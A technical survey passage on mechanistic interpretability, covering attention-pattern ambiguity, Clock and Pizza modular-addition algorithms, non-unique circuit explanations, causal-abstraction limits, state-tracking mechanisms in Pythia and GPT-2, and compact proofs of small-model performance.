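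The balance condition allows a huge variety of attention patterns. Setting all scores to zero, for example, satisfies it and gives every position the same attention. Suppose each opening bracket adds 1 to a coordinate reserved for its type and depth, and its partner subtracts 1 from the same coordinate. In the string `[([]`, the last two brackets cancel, so the sum contains only a square bracket at depth 1 and a round one at depth 2. A ReLU network can then find the deepest entry and determine that the next closing bracket must be round. A stack-like head would put all its attention on the second token, but a uniform head gets the same answer. Wen and colleagues prove that uniform attention is enough for strings of any length, given a mask and a start token, and networks they trained with uniform attention were more than 99% accurate.

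Training doesn't reliably produce the stack-like pattern either. The researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a depth of at most 4. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. Most of the attention patterns were not stack-like, and they changed with the random starting weights. To measure this, the researchers compared models from 40 random starts on a string of 16 brackets, using the sum of squared differences between their attention weights:

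| Second-layer attention | Average difference between two models |
|---|---|
| Trained, with position vectors | 2.20 |
| Trained, without position vectors | 2.27 |
| Trained, with one fixed minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Random attention weights | 2.85 |

The trained models differ from each other almost as much as random patterns do, unless they share a first layer. But a difference of 2.2 doesn't mean the patterns have nothing in common. If two heads each attended to a single position in every row, and those positions always differed between the heads, the difference would be about 30.

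The balance condition was a better guide to the models' behaviour than their attention patterns were. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, models that violated the condition more strongly tended to be less accurate. The researchers then penalized models during training for changing their output when matched brackets were added to the front of a string, which reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. The evidence linking balance to accuracy is experimental, because the theorem for finite lengths has unrealistic requirements. With two bracket types and a depth of 4, it applies only to strings of length 33 or more, and at length 33 it requires a loss below about $2\times10^{-40}$.

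An attention pattern shows how much weight each position gets, but not what information that position supplies or whether another position cancels its contribution. The uniform solution has a simple mechanism that we can understand by looking at the values along with the attention.

Looking at a single weight matrix can be even less informative. Wen and colleagues prove that we can almost always prune a large enough random transformer in two ways that give a chosen matrix the same pruned weights but make the network compute different functions. This is possible because the chosen layer can pass its input along while other layers compute the function. The proof concerns pruned random networks, and the effect may well be less extreme in trained ones. Wen and colleagues also say that their results don't contradict work that traces whole circuits.

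### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition gives the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a fixed number $p$, just as 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. Researchers have studied how small networks learn this task in great detail. In the best-understood solutions, the network places every number on a circle:

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. Networks usually use several circles with different frequencies.

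In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found networks that add the angles of the two numbers using identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb.$$

The score for a possible answer $c$ is then $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. This algorithm, called *Clock*, has to multiply numbers that depend on $a$ by numbers that depend on $b$, which attention can do.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different algorithm in networks whose attention was constant. The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

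$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}2\,\Bigl(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}2,\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}2\Bigr).$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. (The two always have the same sign and differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$.) The score for $c$ is approximately

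$$\Bigl|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}2\Bigr|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is a weakness because it is zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. A network that uses only the midpoint can't distinguish the first pair's sum, 8, from the second's, 10. It therefore needs other circles, on which these pairs are not opposite.

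The two formulas make different predictions about a network's internals, and Zhong and colleagues used these to identify the algorithms. Averaging treats $a$ and $b$ alike, so in a Pizza network, the output should respond in the same way to small changes in either embedding. The score for the correct answer should also depend on $a-b$. They compared two networks trained with $p=59$:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
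|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's gradients for the two inputs | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Variation in the correct answer's score when $a-b$ is fixed, relative to all variation | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was always wrong for certain values of $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the resulting output scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

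Zhong and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers whose attention was a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than attention. Some networks may combine the algorithms, using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. All the networks in this comparison got every validation example right, so you couldn't tell from their answers which algorithm they used.

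Many more networks seemed to use neither algorithm, so showing that a network doesn't use Clock isn't enough to show that it uses Pizza. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers passed the researchers' strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings arranged along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left their mechanisms for future work.

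### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks use versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

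A neuron whose input follows a cosine wave can provide a similar clue. If the modulus is 66 and the frequency is 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron depends only on the remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, no such exact grouping exists. But if we rearrange the 67 numbers in a suitable order around a circle, the neuron is on for one stretch of neighbouring numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an *approximate coset*. Each frequency narrows down the answer in a different way. In their model, the combined score for $c$ is

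$$h(c)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(c-a-b)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the modulus and $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are the frequencies. The correct answer makes every term equal to 1.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from all others. For $n=59$, by their formula, five random frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.5 with at least 90% probability. In experiments with both kinds of attention and with feedforward networks, the number of learned frequencies grew roughly like $\log n$. The exception, which the researchers can't explain, was feedforward networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embeddings, which learned about $n/2$ frequencies.

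They also tested their description by replacing neurons with fitted waves. The networks mostly kept their perfect accuracy, although in the later layers of transformers the fit needed extra terms that depend on $a+b$.

Saying that neurons switch on for approximate cosets adds little to saying that they follow waves, because any cosine is positive on one stretch of a suitably ordered circle. The more substantial finding is that networks with quite different architectures all use such waves in their first layer. This doesn't contradict the differences between Clock and Pizza. McCracken and colleagues themselves compare their abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

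Whether we count one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we include. The shared description predicts how many frequencies a network will learn. To predict which sums the network will get wrong after we remove all but one circle, we need to know whether it uses Clock or Pizza.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Studies of modular addition compare only algorithms that researchers have already thought of. Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search systematically through the possible explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested two common strategies for explaining such a network.

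The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers tested every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to label the neurons with logic gates so that the labels' 0s and 1s were consistent from layer to layer. On average, 535.8 labellings worked for each circuit.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for its variables inside the network. The researchers listed 56 logical formulas for XOR and tested two candidate algorithms by hand. Both fit the network perfectly under interventions, and together they fit in 159 different ways.

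Such ambiguity can arise in a single neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs the number of ones in its input (0, 1 or 2), as in one of the two-neuron XOR networks. If we count outputs above 0.5 as "true", it computes OR, and if we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes AND. In the two-neuron network, only the OR label works, because the other neuron computes AND, and AND alone doesn't determine XOR. If we add a third neuron that computes OR, either label works.

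The totals probably exaggerate the number of distinct mechanisms. Adding an irrelevant connection to a working circuit creates another working circuit, and a subnetwork that can compute XOR by itself may not be what the full network relies on. However, the label search considered only single neurons, so it missed any gate spread over several. The perfect fit of two different algorithms is harder to dismiss than the large totals.

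When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with different widths, the ambiguity grew quickly:

| | Width 2 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of circuit interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of ways to fit an algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

These figures leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to fit an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

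They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which had only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. This is evidence that the problem isn't limited to logic gates, though the part they could search was still tiny.

### Why any algorithm can fit any network

Interventions are supposed to settle which variables a network uses. The framework behind many such tests is *causal abstraction*, which treats an algorithm as a simplified description of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. One task researchers use to test it is to decide whether

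$$(x_1=x_2)=(x_3=x_4),$$

which is true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. An obvious algorithm computes the two inner comparisons and then compares the results.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small ReLU network in which two first-layer neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. Their outputs are equal exactly when $x_1=x_2$, so together the neurons can represent the first comparison. To test this, we run the network on one input, replace the two activations with their values on another input, and check whether the output is what the algorithm predicts. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps for which the prediction is correct.

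In larger networks, a variable may be spread over a whole layer. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. They swap those coordinates, then apply the inverse map to get back to ordinary activations. The map is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

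Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, the test is empty. For any algorithm and any network, there is an alignment map for which all these swaps agree, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
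4. The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, possibly after other swaps, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

We can think of the map as a lookup table that turns each activation vector into a code containing the algorithm's variable and a label for the exact input. If we swap in the variable from another input, the code either stays the same or no longer belongs to any real input. We can choose which activation vector the map returns for a code with no real input, so we choose one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. This works even if the network doesn't use the variable. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

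The second assumption matters because a map can't recover information that a layer has lost. For example, the hidden layer of the XOR network that counts ones doesn't record which bit was on, so no map can find "$x$ but not $y$" in it. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely produce different activations for different inputs if the arithmetic is exact.

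They also trained alignment maps in practice. On the equality task, linear maps worked much worse in a network's third layer than in earlier layers, which would suggest the comparisons had become harder to find there. With nonlinear maps, the difference disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

For language models, the researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so the fifth assumption is false for them and the theorem doesn't apply, but nonlinear maps still aligned the algorithm with them almost perfectly.

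The theorem is about what the researcher's own tool, the alignment map, can represent. A nonlinear alignment map is itself a neural network, and in the equality experiments it had ten layers, while the network it was supposed to explain had three. If the map can produce the algorithm's behaviour by itself, a high score may reflect what the map can do rather than what the network does.

A map can also be too weak, so a low score doesn't prove that a variable is absent. One algorithm for the equality task starts by copying the first input into a variable. Even the nonlinear map reached only about 50% accuracy for this algorithm, although other experiments indicated that the layer did contain the first input. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small.

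### Restrictions on explanations and their costs

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before neural networks became popular. An early proposal was that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states to the steps of that computation. According to Geiger and colleagues, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many people that this criterion was too permissive and that only some mappings should count.

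In their example, a fairly simple mapping changes the mechanism. One circuit for the equality task on bits computes both inner comparisons, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and then compares them. Another computes $B_1$ and the final answer $D$ directly from the inputs and copies $D$ to the output. Because $B_2$ is true exactly when $B_1$ and $D$ are equal, we can translate the second circuit's variables into the first's without losing information. Whether the circuits have different mechanisms depends on which variables we treat as real.

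The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly with the model's ability to do the task, as it should in a useful test. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. This restriction also assumes that the model stores the relevant variables linearly, and we'll miss any that it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found nonlinear representations. They lean towards linear maps in this case but admit they can't formally justify the preference.

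Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues matched variables only to sets of individual neurons, and two different algorithms still fit the same network.

We could instead report how complex a map has to be to reach a given accuracy. An eight-layer map fit the Pythia model throughout training, but maps with one or two layers became accurate only later. So we can learn something about the network from the complexity required. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and Sutter and colleagues say it was never resolved.

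Testing the map on inputs that differ from its training data in a relevant way also helps. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low on sentences with names that had not appeared during training, a problem that an ordinary held-out test set had not revealed. But researchers have to guess which differences matter, and passing one such test doesn't ensure that the map will pass the next.

Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria for explanations. Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. We could also require an explanation to cover all of the network's states and include a reason for leaving out each component it omits. This makes explanations harder to find, and probably longer. They also point to a framework by Vilas and colleagues that tests an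 explanation against several complementary criteria. Each added criterion takes more work, and there is no proof that any number of them will leave just one explanation.

They also ask whether we need a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If we only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough. This is reasonable, but two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree about a new input or intervention, and then it matters which one is right.

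A further option is to treat explanations as equivalent when nothing we care about distinguishes them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method tests whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is:

1. Create variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
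2. Compare internal activations, and check whether a network is more similar to its own variant or to the other network.
3. Repeat this many times. If the two networks share an interpretation, each result should be equally likely, and the score is close to 1. If a network is always more similar to its own variant, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known mechanisms. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and made 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. The four algorithms that sort the numbers averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the two that count them. The score can therefore also reflect broad similarities between algorithms.

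Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this. The average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one from the same family. A few pairs from different families were more similar than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

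The method requires researchers to know which components they can safely change, so for the language models it relied on circuits that others had already found. It also measures similarity with linear transformations, which brings back an assumption about how networks store information. Finally, equivalence depends on the chosen level of detail, and Sun and Toneva show that the definition gives pathological results unless that level is fixed. Clock and Pizza could therefore count as equivalent at the level McCracken and colleagues describe, but as different at the level of whether the network multiplies or averages its inputs.

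## How to use a bound when studying a trained network

Tests on a trained network may leave several explanations standing, so it helps to start with a short list. Bounds can shorten the list before anyone looks at the weights, and constructions can suggest what to put on it. A workable order is:

1. State the behaviour as a function, and give the range of input sizes over which the model performs it.
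2. Find bounds whose assumptions fit the model, using the checklist given earlier.
3. Cross out the mechanisms that these bounds exclude.
4. List the remaining candidates, beginning with known constructions.
5. Find an observation on which the candidates differ. It could be the layer where a quantity first appears, the pattern of errors, the length at which accuracy falls, or the effect of an intervention.
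6. Make that observation on the trained weights.

### What theory leaves possible for a state-tracking model

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied the cup-shuffling task in trained language models, and their work covers every step. The function takes up to 100 moves, each a permutation of three or five objects, and returns the arrangement after every move. They mainly used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model with 12 layers, and fine-tuned it on 900,000 random sequences of 100 moves.

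The model has soft attention and a fixed number of layers, so the limits for logarithmic precision are the relevant ones. With five objects, no fixed number of layers is enough at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. With three objects, a fixed number is enough. We can think of the objects as the corners of a triangle, so that every move is a rotation by $k$ corners, sometimes followed by a flip. An earlier flip reverses the direction of every later rotation. If $e_j$ is 1 when move $j$ includes a flip and 0 otherwise, the total rotation is

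$$\sum_j(-1)^{e_1+\dots+e_{j-1}}\,k_j \pmod 3.$$

A threshold circuit of fixed depth can count the flips before each move and then add up the rotations with the right signs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes a general construction of this kind, which splits a task into simpler components and gives each one its own block of layers. A feedforward lookup turns the results so far into inputs for the next block.

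For five objects, the circuit bound excludes fixed-depth mechanisms that work at every length, but it doesn't exclude any mechanism at 100 moves. Counting layers is more useful here, because a mechanism that applies one move per layer can combine only 13 moves in 12 layers and so can't explain correct answers after 100 moves.

Two candidates from the literature remain. One is the constant-depth method for three objects. The other is composing moves in pairs, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. It takes seven layers for 100 moves because seven layers can combine up to $2^7=128$ moves.

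They also tested a candidate they had not seen in any earlier work, which we can call the parity-first algorithm. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps to produce. The final arrangement is odd exactly when the number of odd moves is odd, so a model can find its parity by counting the odd moves. This rules out half of the possible arrangements. The model can then work out which of the remaining arrangements is correct by composing moves in pairs.

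### Telling the candidates apart

The candidates differ in what a linear probe should be able to read at each layer:

| Candidate | Final arrangement | Parity of the final arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| One move per layer | Readable for one more move after each layer | Not before the arrangement |
| Constant depth (three objects) | Readable at all lengths from some fixed layer | Readable at all lengths from some fixed layer |
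| Pairwise | Readable for twice as many moves after each layer | Not before the arrangement |
| Parity-first | Readable for twice as many moves after each layer | Readable at all lengths from an early layer |

A probe only shows that information is present, so Li and colleagues also intervened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, and warns that we still need to be careful about what we conclude from it.

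They took pairs of sequences that differ only in the first move. They ran the model on one sequence, but at a single layer they replaced the activations at positions 1 to $t$ with those from the other. Then they measured how far the answer moved towards the other sequence's answer.

Suppose there are eight moves and the model composes them in pairs. After two layers, position 4 holds the product of moves 1 to 4, which position 8 reads in the next layer. Replacing positions 1 to 3 therefore doesn't change the answer, but replacing position 4 as well switches it completely. After one layer, replacing positions 1 and 2 is enough. With longer sequences, the number of positions we have to replace keeps doubling in later layers.

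In a parity-first model, the last position already holds a parity that depends on the original first move after the first few layers. If the two first moves have different parities, replacing the earlier positions changes the rest of the answer but not the parity. The model should then give an arrangement with the wrong parity for the new sequence.

The trained models formed two groups, one matching the pairwise algorithm and one the parity-first algorithm. This was true for both three and five objects, and sometimes the only difference between models in different groups was the order of their training data. The tests agreed with each other:

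- **Probes.** In parity-first models trained on three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct arrangement a probability of $\tfrac13$. This is what we'd expect if only the parity were readable, since three of the six arrangements share each parity. In pairwise models, parity was readable only at the final layer or not at all.
- **Interventions.** When the two first moves had the same parity, both groups showed the doubling pattern. When the parities differed, only the pairwise models did, and the parity-first models gave answers with the wrong parity.
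- **Attention.** The researchers looked for heads that attend significantly more to odd moves than to even ones. In parity-first models, the best head did so at 90% of sequence lengths for three objects and 84% for five. In pairwise models, no head averaged more than 6%.
- **Errors.** On longer and longer sequences, the parity-first models began to get the arrangement wrong while the parity was still right. In pairwise models, both went wrong at the same length.

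### What the bound did and did not predict

Pairwise composition was a theoretical construction before anyone found it in these models. Liu and colleagues proposed a version in 2023, and Merrill and Sabharwal proposed another in 2024. Theory also allows a constant-depth method for three objects, but none of the models used it, so a researcher who assumed that training finds the shallowest mechanism would have been wrong.

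All the models were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. For the models trained on five objects, the cause was probably the training length rather than a depth limit. The models trained on three objects failed in the same way, and 12 layers of pairwise composition could in principle handle 4,096 moves.

These models learned parity over 100 moves, even though other transformers couldn't learn it on eight bits. Receiving the correct arrangement after every move during training probably helped, and many of the models had also been pretrained.

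Li and colleagues found that the algorithm a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights, and hardly at all on its size. About half the GPT-2 models learned the pairwise algorithm and half the parity-first one. Pythia models tended to learn the pairwise algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-first one if they were not. First training a model to predict parity made it more likely to learn the parity-first algorithm. Models first trained on artificial text with topics always learned the pairwise algorithm, while starting with random text made no difference. The algorithm matters in practice because pairwise models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

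Li and colleagues stress that these observations are necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm. As with modular addition and XOR, several more detailed mechanisms could fit the observations for "parity-first". In one such model trained on five objects, the activations near the end clustered by the first object's position, and the researchers suspect that the part of the computation that supplements parity relies on heuristics or memorisation.

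### Networks with a known program

It is hard to test an interpretability method on a trained network because nobody knows the right answer in advance. One solution is to test the method on a network whose mechanism was written by hand. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns programs in a language called RASP into transformer weights. Yang and colleagues give recipes for building such networks directly. A feedforward layer can compute any Boolean function of a fixed number of bits exactly, but their recipe for multiplying two numbers is only approximate. Their attention recipes include averaging over all earlier positions and fetching the value at a given position. We can run these pieces in sequence or in parallel.

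When we compile the earlier program for balanced brackets, we know that the network's first layer averages the opening and closing brackets and that its second layer counts violations. We can then give the weights, without the program, to the method we want to test. It should find these quantities and no stack. It should also predict that removing the count of violations makes the network accept the unbalanced string `())(`. Sun and Toneva's test used the same idea on 600 networks with six known algorithms.

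Compiled networks can be too easy a test of a method, because each variable often has its own coordinates. If the network has no layer normalisation, we can fix this by rotating the vectors that pass between layers and adjusting the matrices that read and write them. The network still computes the same function, but its variables no longer line up with single coordinates. A method that fails on a compiled network has a clear fault. Trained networks are messier even than rotated compiled ones, though, so success is only weak evidence that the method will work on a language model.

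### Guarantees about one set of weights

A bound that covers every setting of an architecture's weights can't guarantee that a particular model is accurate, because some settings make the network output zero on every input. To prove that a trained model performs well, we have to use its weights. The most direct proof is to run the model on every possible input, but this quickly takes too much compute as the number of possible inputs grows.

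Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that understanding the mechanism can greatly reduce the computation the proof needs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feedforward layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In every model, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to.

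There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. One of the proofs avoids running most of them. Fix the largest number, the last number (which determines the query) and some wrong answer. The model prefers the right answer if its score is higher. Multiplying the difference between the two scores by the softmax denominator doesn't change its sign, and turns it into a sum with one term per position. Suppose two positions are still free. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the difference has the form

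$$D(a,b)=K+c(a)+c(b)=\tfrac12\bigl(D(a,a)+D(b,b)\bigr).$$

So if the model is right when both free numbers are $a$ and when both are $b$, it is also right when one is $a$ and the other is $b$. We only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The proof deals with order by assuming the worst case.

Other proofs are cheaper still because they don't go through all combinations of three numbers. They use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, and assume the worst about whatever remains. These are the average guarantees over the 151 models:

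| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from small variations | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Proving the 95.3% guarantee takes about four million times less computation than running every input. The last two rows show how much a proof can improve by using a detail of the mechanism. Some quantities in the model barely vary with one of the numbers, and a proof that handles their average separately doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

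The guarantee also measures how good an explanation is. Some of the proofs replace the attention scores with a simplified pattern, and Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose actual scores were closer to this pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that we can grade a mechanistic explanation this way no matter which method produced it.

The main difficulty is that errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. Deeper models make this worse. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible error after layer $\ell$ and the layer can enlarge errors by a factor of at most $K_\ell$, then

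$$\varepsilon_\ell\le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\text{new error at layer }\ell.$$

If a bound allows an error to double at each layer, it allows an error in the first layer to grow to 2,048 times its size by the twelfth.

This recursion comes from *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). Researchers previously had to write each proof by hand, but this paper instead derives the proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of latents to reconstruct many layers. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bound was informative within a single feedforward layer but not for the whole model.

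Much of the error comes from features that feed into the same neuron. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. That should make tighter proofs possible, but nobody has yet obtained a useful bound for a full language model this way.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a bound on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. The bound holds for every point in a continuous region around the activations that a sentence and its paraphrases produce at one layer. Taking the bound into account when training the autoencoder reduced the bound by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay among the strongest throughout the region. The autoencoder may not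 be the only cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21% of the time.

### How useful are the bounds?

Results about what networks can represent are arguably useful mainly when they rule something out, because an impossibility result can end an investigation at once. Large networks can represent almost anything, so learning that they can represent one more function rarely tells us much.

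Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12(z+|z|)$, its output $f(x)$ is a linear function plus a function that is unchanged when we flip the signs of all inputs. Therefore $\tfrac12(f(x)-f(-x))$ is linear. If the network computed the product $x_1x_2x_3$, this expression would equal the product, so the product would have to be linear. But the product equals 1 at $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$. A linear function with these values would equal 3 at the sum of the three points, $(-1,-1,-1)$, where the product is $-1$. Such a network therefore cannot compute the product, whatever its width, training data or optimiser.

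Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, assume that deep networks are expressive enough and want theory to focus on training. They think such a theory could help interpretability by explaining how mechanisms form and by making precise, and if necessary challenging, four common assumptions: that features are directions, that mechanisms sit in particular parts of a network, that each mechanism is active on few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case.

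The state-tracking study supports their emphasis on training, because the bounds couldn't explain why some models learned the pairwise algorithm and others the parity-first one. But much of the theory they have in mind doesn't exist yet, and they list a formal definition of a feature among the open problems. Some existing bounds, such as those on how many sparse features a linear readout can recover, do help with the assumptions.

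Researchers who study transformers through formal languages are more optimistic about constructions. Yang and colleagues see them as a library of idealised circuits that can guide both the design of new architectures and the analysis of existing ones. The discovery of pairwise composition in trained models is good evidence for this view. For induction heads, however, researchers found the mechanism before they proved the lower bound. The parity-first algorithm shows that a library isn't enough, because someone who checked only published constructions would have had no correct description of about half of the GPT-2 models.

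### Common misuses

| Faulty inference | Correction |
|---|---|
| A construction exists, so the model works that way. | Find an observation that separates it from other mechanisms, and test it. |
| Nobody knows a construction, so the model can't do the task. | Only an impossibility proof shows this, and better constructions keep appearing. |
| The task is outside TC0, so a 12-layer model can't do it on 100 tokens. | The limit concerns all lengths, and seven layers can compose 100 moves. |
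| The model does the task on 100 tokens, so the theorem is wrong. | Test longer inputs, and check the theorem's assumptions. |
| The model failed to learn the task, so the architecture can't represent it. | Training can fail on functions that the network could easily represent. |
| The bound grows like $n$, so it applies at $n=1{,}000$. | Work out the constant first. |
| A bound allows a million features or linear pieces, so the model has that many. | The bound gives a maximum, and trained networks may stay far below it. |
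| A probe finds a variable, so the model uses it. | Intervene on the variable and see whether the output changes as predicted. |
| The model needs its written reasoning, so the text describes the computation. | Necessary text can be in code or leave out most steps. |
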